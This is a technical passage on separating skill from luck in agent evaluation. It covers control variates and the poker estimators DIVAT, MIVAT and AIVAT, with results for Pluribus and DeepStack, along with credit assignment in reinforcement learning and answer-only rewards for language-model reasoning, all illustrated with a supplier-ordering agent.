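Small differences in scores take many cases to confirm. If we score forecasts of 80 and 95 percent on the same deliveries from A, the gap between their scores averages 0.0225, with a standard deviation of 0.12. By the formula for amounts, it would take about 176 deliveries to show that the 95 percent forecasts were worse.

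### Subtracting luck with known odds

A control variate is a quantity with a known average that a reviewer subtracts from a result to remove noise without shifting the result's average. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction*, give the general form. If *v* is the result and *w* is another quantity whose average ω is known, then

adjusted result = *v* − *c*(*w* − ω)

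Since *w* − ω averages zero, the adjusted result has the same average as *v*, whatever number *c* is. Its variance is

Var(*v*) + *c*² Var(*w*) − 2*c* Cov(*v*, *w*)

where the covariance, Cov(*v*, *w*), measures how far the two move together. The variance is smallest when *c* = Cov(*v*, *w*)/Var(*w*), which leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the original variance, where ρ is the correlation between *v* and *w*. A correlation of 0.5 removes a quarter of the variance. A correlation of 0.95 removes about 90 percent, so the reviewer needs only a tenth as many results.

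In a game, *w* can be an estimate of how good a player's position is after a chance event, such as the deal of a card. With *c* set to 1, the correction is

adjusted result = result − (value after the chance event − expected value before it)

Suppose a player is equally likely to get a strong hand, worth +10 on average, or a weak one, worth −10. Before the deal, the expected value is 0. A player who wins 12 with a strong hand scores 12 − (10 − 0) = 2. A player who loses 9 with a weak hand scores −9 − (−10 − 0) = 1, because they lost less than such a hand loses on average.

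The estimates of each hand's value (the evaluator) don't have to be accurate. Suppose a poor evaluator puts a strong hand at +6 and a weak one at −2, so the expected value before the deal is 2. The table shows what happens to a player who always wins 12 with strong hands and loses 9 with weak ones.

| | Strong hand | Weak hand | Average over 50 strong and 50 weak hands | Average over 60 strong and 40 weak hands |
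|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw result | 12 | −9 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Adjusted, good evaluator | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Adjusted, poor evaluator | 8 | −5 | 1.5 | 2.8 |

The player's true average is 1.5. After a lucky run of 60 strong hands, the raw record overstates it by 2.1. Adjusting with the good evaluator cuts the error to 0.1, and even the poor evaluator reduces it. The adjustment only works if strong and weak hands are equally likely. If the dealer's pack gave strong hands 60 percent of the time, the player's true average would be 3.6 and the adjusted figures would be too low.

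The supplier agent can treat strikes in the same way. Leaving aside the cost of the check, an agent that checks for strikes can expect to score 60 in a strike week, when it orders from B, and 84.2 in any other week, or 83 overall. The correction for a strike week is therefore 83 − 60 = +23. With this correction, an agent that ordered from B in a strike week scores 83 on average, while one that ordered from A without checking scores 23 because it got no goods on time. The correction removes the bad luck of the strike but not the 60 that the second agent lost by failing to check.

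### DIVAT and MIVAT

Poker researchers developed these corrections because luck can hide a player's skill for a very long time. *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance* (Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues, 2006) describes a hand in which Alice holds two jacks and Bob holds a six and a five. The first three shared cards include two sixes, and Alice loses a large pot. The paper concludes that Alice outplayed Bob, because she lost one large bet less than a typical player would have and he missed a chance to raise.

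Two older methods have drawbacks. In duplicate bridge, several pairs of players play the same deals, and organisers compare their scores. This removes the luck of the deal, but it requires a specially arranged contest and leaves in any later luck. Poker players compare their choices with what they would have done if they had seen their opponents' cards. That comparison is biased because it holds players responsible for information they couldn't have had.

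Zinkevich and colleagues proved that the sum of corrections for chance events, which they call the advantage sum, gives an unbiased estimate with any evaluator if the reviewer knows the odds of those events. The expected value before each event is the average of the possible values after it, weighted by the true odds, so the correction averages zero however the players behave. A perfect evaluator gives the smallest variance that any unbiased method can achieve with the same knowledge.

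Their evaluator came from DIVAT, the Ignorant Value Assessment Tool, which uses a betting policy designed by a poker expert to estimate the value of each position. When a program played 70,000 hands of limit poker, where bet sizes are fixed, against itself, DIVAT cut the standard deviation from 4.9 to 2.1 small bets per hand, so the researchers needed 5.7 times fewer hands for the same accuracy. When an expert played against the program, they needed 7.2 times fewer. After 500 of those hands, the raw winnings were inconclusive (*p* = 0.23), but DIVAT showed that the expert was better (*p* < 0.0001). The *p*-value is the chance of a result at least that good if the expert were no better than the program.

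Writing such a policy for every game is difficult. White and Bowling (2009), in *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation*, therefore had a program learn the evaluator from earlier hands. They divided a player's result into three parts:

result = skill + luck + value of the starting position

Luck is the sum of the changes in estimated value caused by chance, and skill is the sum of the changes caused by the players' actions. A player's "skill" therefore includes opponents' blunders. White and Bowling calculated the value before each deal as the average of the values after every possible deal, weighted by the known odds, so that luck averages zero.

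Their method, MIVAT (the Informed Value Assessment Tool), learned from 450,000 hands and was tested on 50,000 others in two-player games. In limit poker, it cut the standard deviation from 5.67 to 2.39, almost as low as DIVAT's 2.24. It helped less in no-limit poker, where players can bet everything they have, but it still cut the standard deviation from 42.3 to 32.4, so about 40 percent fewer hands were needed for the same precision. White and Bowling thought that better descriptions of the betting might improve MIVAT further.

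### AIVAT

MIVAT leaves in the luck that comes from players' own random choices. Good poker players vary their play to stay unpredictable, for example by bluffing with some weak hands and folding others. *AIVAT*, the action-informed value assessment tool (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), removes much of this luck too. If the reviewer knows how often a player's policy bluffs in a given situation, the reviewer can treat the decision to bluff as a chance event with known odds. AIVAT therefore scores the policy rather than the choice it happened to produce.

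It also replaces the actual result with an average over all the private cards the known player could have held, given how that player acted. The opponent couldn't see those cards and would have acted in the same way. For a finished hand *z*, the estimate is

AIVAT(*z*) = Σ π(*z*′) *v*(*z*′) / Σ π(*z*′) + the sum of all corrections *k*

where *z*′ runs over the versions of the hand with different private cards, *v* is what each version pays, and π is the part of its probability that comes from chance and the known player's policy. For each chance event or known player's choice,

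*k* = Σₐ Σₕ π(*h*·*a*) *u*ₕ(*a*) / Σₕ π(*h*) − Σₕ π(*h*·*a*₀) *u*ₕ(*a*₀) / Σₕ π(*h*·*a*₀)

Here *h* ranges over situations that look the same to the opponent, *a* ranges over the cards or actions that could come next, *a*₀ is the one that did, and *u* is the evaluator's estimate. The first fraction is the expected value before the event and the second is the value after it, so *k* is the simple correction with its sign reversed.

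To prove that AIVAT is unbiased, Burch and colleagues multiply *k* by the probability of each possible hand and add up the results. The opponent's probabilities are the same for every *h* and cancel out, so the reviewer doesn't need to know the opponent's policy. The two fractions then have equal sums, so *k* averages zero. Players therefore can't raise their expected score by adapting their play to the method.

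| Method | Luck it removes | What it needs, besides the odds of the cards and a full record of each hand |
|---|---|---|
| DIVAT | Luck of the cards | A betting policy written by an expert |
| MIVAT | Luck of the cards | Many earlier hands to learn from |
| AIVAT | Luck of the cards and of known players' random choices | An evaluator and the exact policy of at least one player |

Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on a million no-limit hands in which a weak program played itself. AIVAT reduced the standard deviation from 26.0 chips per hand to 8.1, while MIVAT reduced it to 21.3. AIVAT's reduction of about 68 percent means that roughly a tenth as many hands are needed for the same precision. In a tiny version of poker with a nearly perfect evaluator, AIVAT removed 99.8 percent of the standard deviation. When the opponent raised and called at random, the reduction was only 48 to 75 percent,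 because the evaluator assumed good play.

Players compare results in units of the big blind, a forced bet, and a strong professional wins about 5 big blinds per 100 hands. Given the standard deviations from the million-hand test, confirming that such a player is ahead would take about 417,000 hands using raw chips and about 40,500 using AIVAT.

### Claudico, DeepStack and Pluribus

In 2015, a poker program called Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals, who each spent dozens of hours playing. It lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, a huge margin in poker, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. The organisers had already tried to reduce luck by dealing mirrored cards to pairs of professionals in separate rooms, which helps only modestly (Schmid, 2021, *Search in Imperfect Information Games*). A method that needed a tenth as many hands would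 have given equally strong evidence from 8,000.

DeepStack, a later program, played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals in 2016. Its raw winnings were 49 big blinds per 100 hands, give or take 22. Schmid reports that AIVAT gave almost the same estimate with a margin of error of only 4. Reaching that precision with raw winnings would have taken about 30 times as many hands. By AIVAT's estimates, DeepStack was ahead of all 11 professionals who finished their 3,000 hands, and its lead was statistically significant against all but the best of them.

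For Pluribus, which played no-limit poker at tables with five professionals, the correction turned a loss into an estimated win. Kim and Sandholm report that over 10,000 hands it lost 7.0 big blinds per 100 hands before correction, with a standard error (the standard deviation of the average) of 8.8. Its estimated win rate after the AIVAT correction was +4.8, with a standard error of 2.5. Facebook AI (2019), which helped to develop Pluribus, says that top professionals commonly lose over 10,000 hands through bad luck. With a standard error of 8.8, a player whose true rate is +4.8 would lose chips over that many hands about 29 percent of the time.

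A program that only broke even would score as well as Pluribus did about 3 percent of the time. The result passes a one-sided 5 percent test, though a 95 percent confidence interval would barely include zero. Facebook AI also reports a separate experiment in which three professionals took turns playing against five copies of Pluribus and lost 2.3 big blinds per 100 hands overall, which strengthens the case that Pluribus was the better player.

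*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) found the same reversal with language models from early 2026. Each model played 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a very strong poker program whose policy the researchers knew. In chips, GPT-5.4 won 29.1 big blinds per 100 hands and Claude Opus 4.6 won 20.9. After the correction for luck, they scored −17.8 and −20.4.

GPT-5.4 won 29.1 before any correction for luck. Averaging over the cards the opponent might have held reduced that to 5.5, and subtracting 9.6 for lucky cards and 13.8 for the opponent's random choices reduced it to −17.8. The 5,000 hands cost $1,915 to run, so ten times as many would have cost about $19,000.

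A corrected record still measures performance only against the opponents in it. Provost and colleagues point out that their program doesn't adapt to its opponents. It therefore can't exploit a predictable player, just as someone who plays rock, paper, scissors at random can't exploit an opponent who always plays rock.

### Fixing the evaluator beforehand

The proof that any evaluator gives an unbiased estimate assumes that nobody has chosen the evaluator to suit the results. Suppose a player breaks even over four hands, three of them strong and one weak. If the evaluator values a strong hand at +20 and a weak one at −20, the average correction is (3 × 20 − 20)/4 = 10, and subtracting it gives an adjusted score of −10. Swapping the two values changes the score to +10. A reviewer who already knows that most of the hands were strong can therefore get either score by choosing the values.

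Kim and Sandholm showed this on a much larger scale with the 10,000 hands that Pluribus played against professionals. They didn't have Pluribus's policy, so they used MIVAT and gave the evaluator a separate adjustable value for every situation that occurred or could have occurred in those hands. They then adjusted the values to make each player's scores vary as little as possible. With these values, all 14 players appeared to win more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, with small standard errors. This is impossible, because poker players win their chips from one another.

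They then adjusted the values to make a chosen player look as good or as bad as possible, and could "show" that the same player had won or lost. This worked for every player, and the weakest of the 28 results had a *p*-value below 10⁻⁶³. Kim and Sandholm conclude that reviewers must fix the evaluator before they see the data. They don't dispute the original result for Pluribus, and know of no published use of AIVAT that broke this rule. An evaluator can still learn from data if those data are separate from the hands under review, as in White and Bowling's test.

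An agent reviewing itself can list in advance the events it will correct for, with their odds and values, and apply the list to good and bad weeks alike. Otherwise, it may be tempted to decide after a bad month which events counted as bad luck. It might then count A's strike but forget the week when a cancelled order let A deliver early.

Kim and Sandholm also tried to reduce noise by giving less weight to hands for which the evaluator was unsure. They trained an evaluator that estimates its own uncertainty, always testing it on hands outside its training set. Each hand's score *s* then gets a weight equal to 1 divided by the estimated variance of that score, and the final estimate is

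Σ(weight × *s*) / Σ weight

Weighting reduced the evaluator's standard error from 9.9 to 7.5 big blinds per 100 hands, equivalent to needing 43 percent fewer hands for the same precision. But the unweighted evaluator was noisier than the raw chip results, which had a standard error of 8.8. Compared with the raw results, the weighted evaluator would need about 27 percent fewer hands. AIVAT's standard error was far lower, at 2.5, but it relied on knowing the program's policy.

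The weighted average may also be biased. If the evaluator is less sure about large pots and a player does best in them, the weights will make that player look worse. With many hands, the bias is approximately

Cov(weight, *s*) / average weight

Kim and Sandholm estimated the bias from weighting at only 0.3 big blinds per 100 hands for their main evaluator. For two others, they estimated it at 8.0, while weighting reduced the standard error by just 0.9, so weighting seems to have made those estimates worse. A bias of 8.0 is hard to reconcile with their argument that the statistical assumptions behind all three evaluators make the weighted estimate unbiased.

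### When the odds are unknown

Outside games, an agent rarely knows exact odds. It can estimate them from separate records, such as a weather service's figures for snow, but an error in the odds makes the corrected score wrong, and more results won't fix it. If strikes at A happen in 8 percent of weeks, not the assumed 5, the strike correction will overstate the agent's score by about 0.03 × 24.2 = 0.7 a week. That may be acceptable when the agent is comparing two suppliers that differ by 20, but not when they differ by 1.

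The agent can also compare its results with those of others who faced the same conditions, as in duplicate bridge. If another customer of A also got its goods late that week, the shared delay is probably not due to anything the agent did. The agent doesn't need to know the odds of a delay to make this comparison, but it learns only whether it did better than the other customer. The comparison also adds the other customer's luck to the result. If the two customers' results are equally variable, subtracting one from the other reduces the noise only when their correlation is above 0.5.

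In a simulation, the computer's random number generator produces the chance events, so their odds are available even if the rest of the system is too complicated to describe. White and Bowling suggest comparing the situation just before and just after each random draw, for example in simulated robot football.

An agent can also create known odds by making some of its choices at random. If it picks randomly between two similar suppliers and records the probabilities, it can later estimate how a different policy would have done by giving more weight to the choices that policy would make more often. Designers of recommendation systems, which choose what to show people online, use this method to test new policies on old records. The estimates can be very noisy, and *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits* (2024) derives the control variate that reduces their variance most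 without adding bias.

If none of these methods is practical, the agent should leave the results uncorrected and allow for their full uncertainty. It can still grade each decision from its log without waiting for hundreds of deliveries, because a misread record or a skipped check is visible after a single order.

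## Credit for single actions in reinforcement learning

Correcting a whole record for luck shows how well an agent did overall, but not which of its actions helped. Identifying those actions is called credit assignment, and researchers have studied it most closely in reinforcement learning.

A reinforcement learning program moves through a series of situations, or states. In each state it takes an action, receives a numerical reward (often zero) and reaches a new state, which may depend partly on chance. The return is the sum of the rewards. Programs usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that comes *t* steps later by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. The aim is to find the policy with the highest average return. The value of a state, V(*s*), is the average return from that state on under the current policy. The action value, Q(*s*, *a*), is the average return if the program takes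 action *a* first and follows its policy after that.

### Baselines and advantages

The simplest learning rule, REINFORCE, makes each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021) point out in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that this credits an action with every later reward, whether or not the action caused it. The rule is right on average because effects unrelated to the action cancel out, but this can take a very large number of runs.

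Suppose the supplier agent is still learning and orders from A half the time and from B the other half. Its average result rises by 80 − 60 = 20 as the probability of choosing A goes from 0 to 1. REINFORCE estimates this slope from single orders. It divides each result by the probability of the choice, which here doubles it, and negates results from B. An on-time delivery from A yields an estimate of 200, one from B yields −200, and a late delivery from either yields 0. The estimates average 0.5 × 160 − 0.5 × 120 = 20, which matches the slope, but their standard deviation is 166.

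Subtracting a baseline from the result before doubling reduces this noise. The usual baseline is the value of the state, here 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 60 = 70. The estimates become 60 or −140 after an order from A, and −60 or 140 after an order from B. They still average 20, but their standard deviation falls to 89, so the agent needs about 3.5 times fewer orders for the same precision. The baseline adds no bias because it is the same for both suppliers.

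The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the policy does on average in the same state:

Adv(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

Choosing A has an advantage of 80 − 70 = +10, and choosing B has one of −10. If the agent knew these advantages and used them instead of the results, every order would give an estimate of exactly 20, whether or not the goods came on time. In practice, the agent has to estimate them from the same noisy results.

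### Splitting a return into skill and luck

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, show how to divide the return from a single run exactly between the agent's actions and chance. They treat chance as the choices of an imaginary second agent, nature, which picks the next state after each of the agent's actions. Nature's advantage is how much better the new state is than the average state that could have followed:

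N(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = V(*s*′) − E[V(next state) | *s*, *a*]

The agent's own advantage is the immediate reward *r*, plus the discounted average value of the next state, minus the value of the current one:

Adv(*s*, *a*) = *r* + γ E[V(next state) | *s*, *a*] − V(*s*)

Multiplying nature's advantage by γ and adding it to the agent's makes the average cancel. For step *t*, this leaves

Advₜ + γNₜ = *r*ₜ + γV(*s*ₜ₊₁) − V(*s*ₜ)

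The last step is to multiply each line by γᵗ and add up all the lines. The rewards add up to the return, G. Each state's value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so every value cancels except that of the starting state. Therefore

G = V(*s*₀) + Σ γᵗ Advₜ + Σ γᵗ⁺¹ Nₜ

The return equals the value of the starting state, plus the sum of the agent's advantages (skill), plus the sum of nature's advantages (luck). If the environment is deterministic, the luck sum is zero.

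For the suppliers, the new state is either "on time", worth 100, or "late", worth 0. Without discounting, the four possible weeks divide up as follows.

| Week | Starting value | Skill | Luck | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, on time | 70 | +10 | +20 | 100 |
| A, late | 70 | +10 | −80 | 0 |
| B, on time | 70 | −10 | +40 | 100 |
| B, late | 70 | −10 | −60 | 0 |

The late delivery from A therefore still gets +10 for skill. An on-time delivery from B brings the same 100 as one from A, but through a worse choice and better luck. If γ were 0.9 and the delivery came one step after the order, the late week would split into 63 + 9 − 72 = 0.

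White and Bowling made the same kind of division for poker hands. "Skill" here is relative to the agent's current policy. For an agent that always orders from A, the starting value is 80 and choosing A adds nothing. In longer tasks, the luck terms also depend on the policy, because a fortunate event is worth more to an agent that knows how to use it.

Pan and Schölkopf use the identity to learn all three parts from recorded runs, including runs made under a different policy. The program finds the values and advantages that best reproduce the returns, subject to two conditions. The agent's advantages must average zero over the policy's choices, and nature's advantages must average zero over the chance events that can follow each action. Without the second condition, the program could attribute every difference between runs to luck. Enforcing this condition requires the probabilities of those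 events, which the program usually has to estimate with a separate model.

### Two meanings of "what if"

After the late delivery, the agent may ask what would have happened if it had ordered from B instead. Mesnard and colleagues distinguish this kind of question, "What would have happened if", from "What would happen if".

"What would happen if" means drawing the chance events again. Over newly drawn weeks, ordering from B would be worse by 20 on average, and this comparison measures decision quality.

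Asking what would have happened if the agent had ordered from B means keeping that week's luck the same. The reviewer works out which chance events occurred, changes the order from A to B, and works out the result with the same events. If B's deliveries ran on time that week, ordering from B would have brought 100, whereas the agent got 0, so it ended up 100 worse off even though its choice was sound.

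Both comparisons give the same average gain over many weeks. With independent delays, A beats B by 100 in 32 percent of weeks and loses by 100 in 12 percent, for an average gain of 20.

The suppliers' separate records can't show what B would have done in a week when A was late. If the same bad weather caused all of A's delays and half of B's, A would still be on time 80 percent of the time and B 60 percent, but B would be late whenever A was. Choosing A would then never cause a delay that choosing B would have avoided. To find out whether the delays coincide in this way, the agent needs results from both suppliers for the same weeks, perhaps from another customer.

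A log that leaves out the reason for a choice can cause an even worse problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives a proof that also applies to the suppliers. Suppose the agent follows a private tip that it doesn't record, orders from each supplier half the time and always gets its goods on time. Perhaps A would have been on time every week, while B would have been late in every week the agent chose A. A would then be better by 50 on average. But the log would be the same if the suppliers were swapped, so no analysis of the orders and deliveries alone could show which supplier is better.

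### Using hindsight without taking credit for luck

Mesnard and colleagues account for luck in a particular run to make learning less noisy. They imagine Alice, who is new in town and plays badly in a football game that her team wins because of a strong teammate, Megan. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, REINFORCE makes all of Alice's actions more likely, including her mistakes. An ordinary baseline doesn't help, because Alice didn't know how good Megan was and could only expect an even chance of winning, which gives a baseline of 0. A baseline that includes Megan's skill, which Alice discovered during the game, would be close to +1, leaving almost no credit for Alice's play.

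The same correction works for the supplier agent. Suppose unforecast snow falls in 20 percent of weeks. A delivers on time in 40 percent of snowy weeks and 90 percent of other weeks, and B in 20 and 70 percent, so their overall rates are still 80 and 60 percent. For an agent that chooses each supplier half the time, the baseline is 30 in snowy weeks and 80 in other weeks. A late delivery from A in the snow now counts as −30 instead of −70. A's average advantage is still +10 in both kinds of week.

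The information must not reveal which action the agent took. An apology from A's driver would explain the late delivery, but it would also show that the agent had ordered from A. In the extreme case, the baseline includes all the information and equals the result every time, so no action gets any credit. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, since the agent concludes that chance controls everything.

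Their method, counterfactual credit assignment, learns a summary of each run that helps to predict the return. A second network is trained to predict the agent's action from the summary, and the summary is penalised if it makes the action easier to predict. They proved that when the summary and the action are independent given the state, the learning signal stays unbiased and the advantage estimates are no noisier than with an ordinary baseline. The method holds part of the run's luck fixed to learn more quickly which action is better on average.

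In one test, a program had to pick up a key in one room, collect apples in the next and open a door in the last for a reward of 1. In the noisy version, each run randomly set the value of every apple to either 1 or 10, which hid the small benefit of having the key. A standard method needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80 percent chance of opening the door, and the new method learned much faster. When the apples were always worth 1, both methods solved the task. In a simpler test with almost no noise, the new method did worse than the standard one because its summary contained some information about the agent's action, so it attributed part of the agent's own effect to chance.

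### Counterfactual Shapley credit

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) compares each run with simulated runs in which a baseline policy chooses some of the actions again. A simulated run keeps the recorded chance events as long as its states and actions match the original. Once it departs from the original, it draws new chance events, so the method uses both kinds of counterfactual.

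If A delivers late and the baseline policy picks each supplier half the time, half the simulated runs choose A again and keep the late delivery, worth 0. The other half choose B and draw a new delivery, worth 60 on average. The runs average 30, so the agent's order gets a credit of 0 − 30 = −30. An on-time delivery from A gets 100 − (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60) = +20. Over many weeks, the credit for choosing A averages 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 30 = 10, which is its advantage. The credit for a single week still depends on luck, so a sound choice can get a negative score.

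When several actions contribute to a result, the method divides the credit using Shapley values from game theory. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 by picking up a key and opening a door, and the baseline policy never does either. Replacing either action with the baseline's loses the whole reward, and then replacing the other loses nothing more. An action's Shapley value is the extra loss from replacing it, averaged over every order in which the actions could be replaced, so the key and the door each get one-half. The number of combinations doubles with each additional action, so Li and colleagues estimate the values from a sample.

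They tested the method on SkillLuck, a 100-step task in which the program's first action chooses a branch. On the skill branch, the final action earns a reward of either 1 or 0. On the luck branch, an early coin toss decides whether the program gets a similar reward, and its later actions have no effect on the outcome. The best policy is to choose the skill branch and get the final action right.

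For a program that acts at random, the advantage of the first action is zero, because both branches yield an average reward of one-half. Shapley credit gives the first action more credit when the program chose the skill branch and then acted correctly. Li and colleagues report that none of the other methods they compared correctly credited both the first and the last action.

Without added noise, several older methods learned the task at least as well as theirs. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, their method succeeded most often, while REINFORCE and PPO, a widely used successor, failed. The simulated runs share some of the original run's noise, which cancels when the runs are compared. The method doubled the number of steps per run but needed at most a quarter as many runs. It requires a simulator that can replay a run with different actions, which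 many real tasks lack.

Credit depends on the baseline policy as well as on the action. Choosing A gets a credit of 10 if the baseline picks either supplier at random, 20 if it always picks B, and 0 if it always picks A. Li and colleagues show the same effect in a small grid world, where a program needs 13 steps to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. When the baseline moves at random, nearly every step gets similar credit, because one mistake would ruin the run. When the baseline walks towards the goal but ignores walls, collecting the key and opening the door still get credit, but the steps after the door get almost none, because the baseline would have taken them anyway. An agent that gives itself credit for a decision should therefore state the baseline it used.

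### Programs that copy lucky gambles

Some programs skip credit assignment and imitate their best runs. A Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, learns from recorded runs to predict each action from the state and the return that followed. The user then specifies a high return, and the program chooses the actions that usually came before such returns. This is a form of outcome bias, because it treats an action as a good example whenever the result was good.

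Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an example with three actions that the recorded runs use equally often. One always gives a reward of 1. The other two are gambles, one of which sometimes gives 1 but averages −2.5. Among the runs that returned 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took this gamble. A program asked for a return of 1 copies those proportions, and so averages 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5 = −0.17. More data doesn't help, because the failed gambles are never among the runs it imitates.

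*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one action always gives a reward of 10 and another has a 1 percent chance of leading to a reward of 100. A program asked for a reward of 100 takes the gamble, even though its average reward is only 1.

Paster and colleagues proved that such a program can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that a run reached it gives no information about the run's luck. Their fix, ESPER, sorts runs into groups that should help predict what the agent did but not how the environment responded. It then replaces each run's return with its group's average, so a winning gamble gets the same label as a losing one. On a scale where the best possible average is 1, ESPER scored 1.0 on the gambling task, compared with −0.02 for the Decision Transformer. It scored 0.99 compared with 0.8 on Connect Four against a partly random opponent,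 and 0.81 compared with 0.57 on the puzzle game 2048.

Yang and colleagues object that ESPER doesn't allow for randomness in rewards, and that it can blend two very different ways of acting if they have the same average return. Their method learns a summary of what follows in each run and removes from it any information about chance rewards or events. It then estimates the average return for many possible summaries and acts on the one with the highest estimate.

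*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that imitating high-return runs finds the best policy only under strict conditions, including an environment with almost no randomness. Russo (2026) proved in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that exactly imitating successful runs at least never makes a policy worse, provided that each run either succeeds or fails and the aim is to succeed as often as possible.

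For the agent that picks each supplier half the time, A accounts for 80 of every 140 on-time deliveries. Copying the successful weeks raises its share of orders from A to 57 percent and its average result from 70 to 71.4. This relative gain of 2 percent matches Russo's formula for a single choice, which is the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the action values to their average, or (10/70)². The agent would need to repeat the process eight times to choose A 90 percent of the time. Russo describes the method's typical failure as barely changing the policy when the options succeed at similar rates.

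Copying only the choices that led to exceptional results can make an agent perform worse. Suppose a third supplier, C, delivers so early in 10 percent of weeks that the goods are worth 150, and is late in all the others. Its deliveries are worth 15 on average. An agent that has tried all three suppliers equally often averages about 52. If it then copies only its choices from weeks worth more than 100, it will order from C every time and average 15.

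Russo found the same pattern in a simulation with 100 options, where one reliably returned about 0.9 and the others averaged 0.5 but varied widely. Copying results above a fairly high threshold worked better than copying ordinary successes, because the reliable option passed the threshold most often. When the threshold was too high, the program favoured the most volatile options and did worse than before. Russo also gives a safer way to handle results of different sizes, by labelling each run a success with a probability proportional to its return. In the three-supplier example, this would raise the average from 52 to 66.

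### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Developers often train language models on problems whose final answers a program can check. In a common method, GRPO, the model writes several solutions to the same problem, and each solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, and two of eight solutions are right, those two get an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and the others get −0.25. Every token (a word or part of a word) in a solution gets the same advantage, including the tokens of a faulty step that happened to do no harm.

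*ContextRL* (2026) describes a model that chose the right answer to a question about two pairs of magnets after wrongly claiming that one pair attracted. A reward for the final answer would have reinforced the mistake along with the rest of the solution. According to *FAPO* (2025), such cases made up 20 to 40 percent of solutions with correct answers across various language models. Their share stayed near 30 percent during training, even as the models got more answers right.

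Rewarding right answers can still favour sound reasoning on average. Suppose a model reasons soundly half the time. Sound reasoning gives the right answer in 90 percent of cases, and unsound reasoning in 30 percent. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.6, and subtracting it leaves +0.4 for a right answer and −0.6 for a wrong one. Sound reasoning then gets 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.6 = +0.3 on average, and unsound reasoning gets −0.3, although a quarter of the right answers come from unsound reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) makes a similar argument for answer-based training, but acknowledges that it may reinforce a model's bias if the bias happens to produce right answers. If a shortcut works as often as sound reasoning on the training problems, both get the same average reward.

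Evidence suggests this is a practical problem. In tests on questions with images, *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) found that training on answers alone raised accuracy, but not the share of answers that were both right and consistent with the model's reasoning. That share averaged 47.4 percent across five benchmarks. It reached 54.7 percent when training also ranked the correct solutions to each problem by the quality of their reasoning.

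### What rewards for steps add

A process reward model scores each step of a solution as well as the answer. Its training labels may come from people, or from having a language model finish the solution many times from each point. If six of eight attempts succeed when started just before a step, and two of eight succeed when started just after it, the step has an estimated advantage of −0.5. Adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text, so what Pan and Schölkopf call nature adds no luck, and any luck comes from the model's random choice of words.

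A step that often leads to a right answer isn't necessarily correct, because the model may correct the error later. Step scores can also be too high for mistakes that are fluently written. In *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) give an example in which a model had to find the largest possible value of an expression with four variables. The correct answer is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The model assumed all four variables were equal and answered 0.75, but its orderly argument received a process score of 0.736.

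To stop such scores from rewarding failure, they subtract the average score of the wrong solutions to the same problem, much like a control variate. The average here was 0.643, which reduced the bonus to 0.093. The average bonus for wrong solutions is then zero, but better ones still rank above worse ones. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this raised accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark from 69.7 percent with answer rewards alone to 74.9 percent.

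*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu et al., 2025) uses step scores to choose which solutions to train on. It keeps right answers with well-supported steps and wrong answers with poorly supported ones, and drops solutions where the answer's correctness and the step scores conflict. This improved both the answers and the reasoning. A reviewer who took the same approach would learn only from decisions whose quality and outcome agree. That would avoid rewarding good luck, but it would also ignore sound decisions that turned out badly.

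### Why results reveal less in agent tasks

Rewards for outcomes can teach a model to check steps if the outcome depends closely on them. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge solutions by writing out their reasoning, marking each step right or wrong and giving an overall verdict. They rewarded only the verdict. After training on 3,200 examples, one small model raised its score for finding the first error in mathematical solutions from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. On tasks in which language models search for information and use tools, its accuracy rose only from 43.7 to 49.1 percent.

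Fan and colleagues explain the difference with a lower limit on how much the model's thoughts must reveal about the steps:

information about the steps ≥ uncertainty about the outcome − uncertainty due to wrong verdicts − uncertainty left once the steps are known

All the terms are in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose right and wrong outcomes are equally likely and the verdict is wrong 10 percent of the time, which subtracts 0.47 bits from the limit. In mathematics, knowing which steps are valid nearly determines whether the answer is right, so the last term is close to zero and the thoughts must contain at least 0.53 bits about the steps. If sound steps succeed only 80 percent of the time and unsound ones 20 percent, the last term is 0.72 and the limit falls below zero, so the model could give good verdicts without checking the steps, perhaps by detecting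 that a tool had returned an error.

An agent may also fail because of something it didn't do, such as a search it never ran, so there may be no faulty step to find. Zhang adds that these tasks often take from 10 to more than 100 turns, and that a bad result may come from a poor choice, missing information that no action could have supplied, or a reasonable attempt to find out more. Most current methods don't separate these cases.

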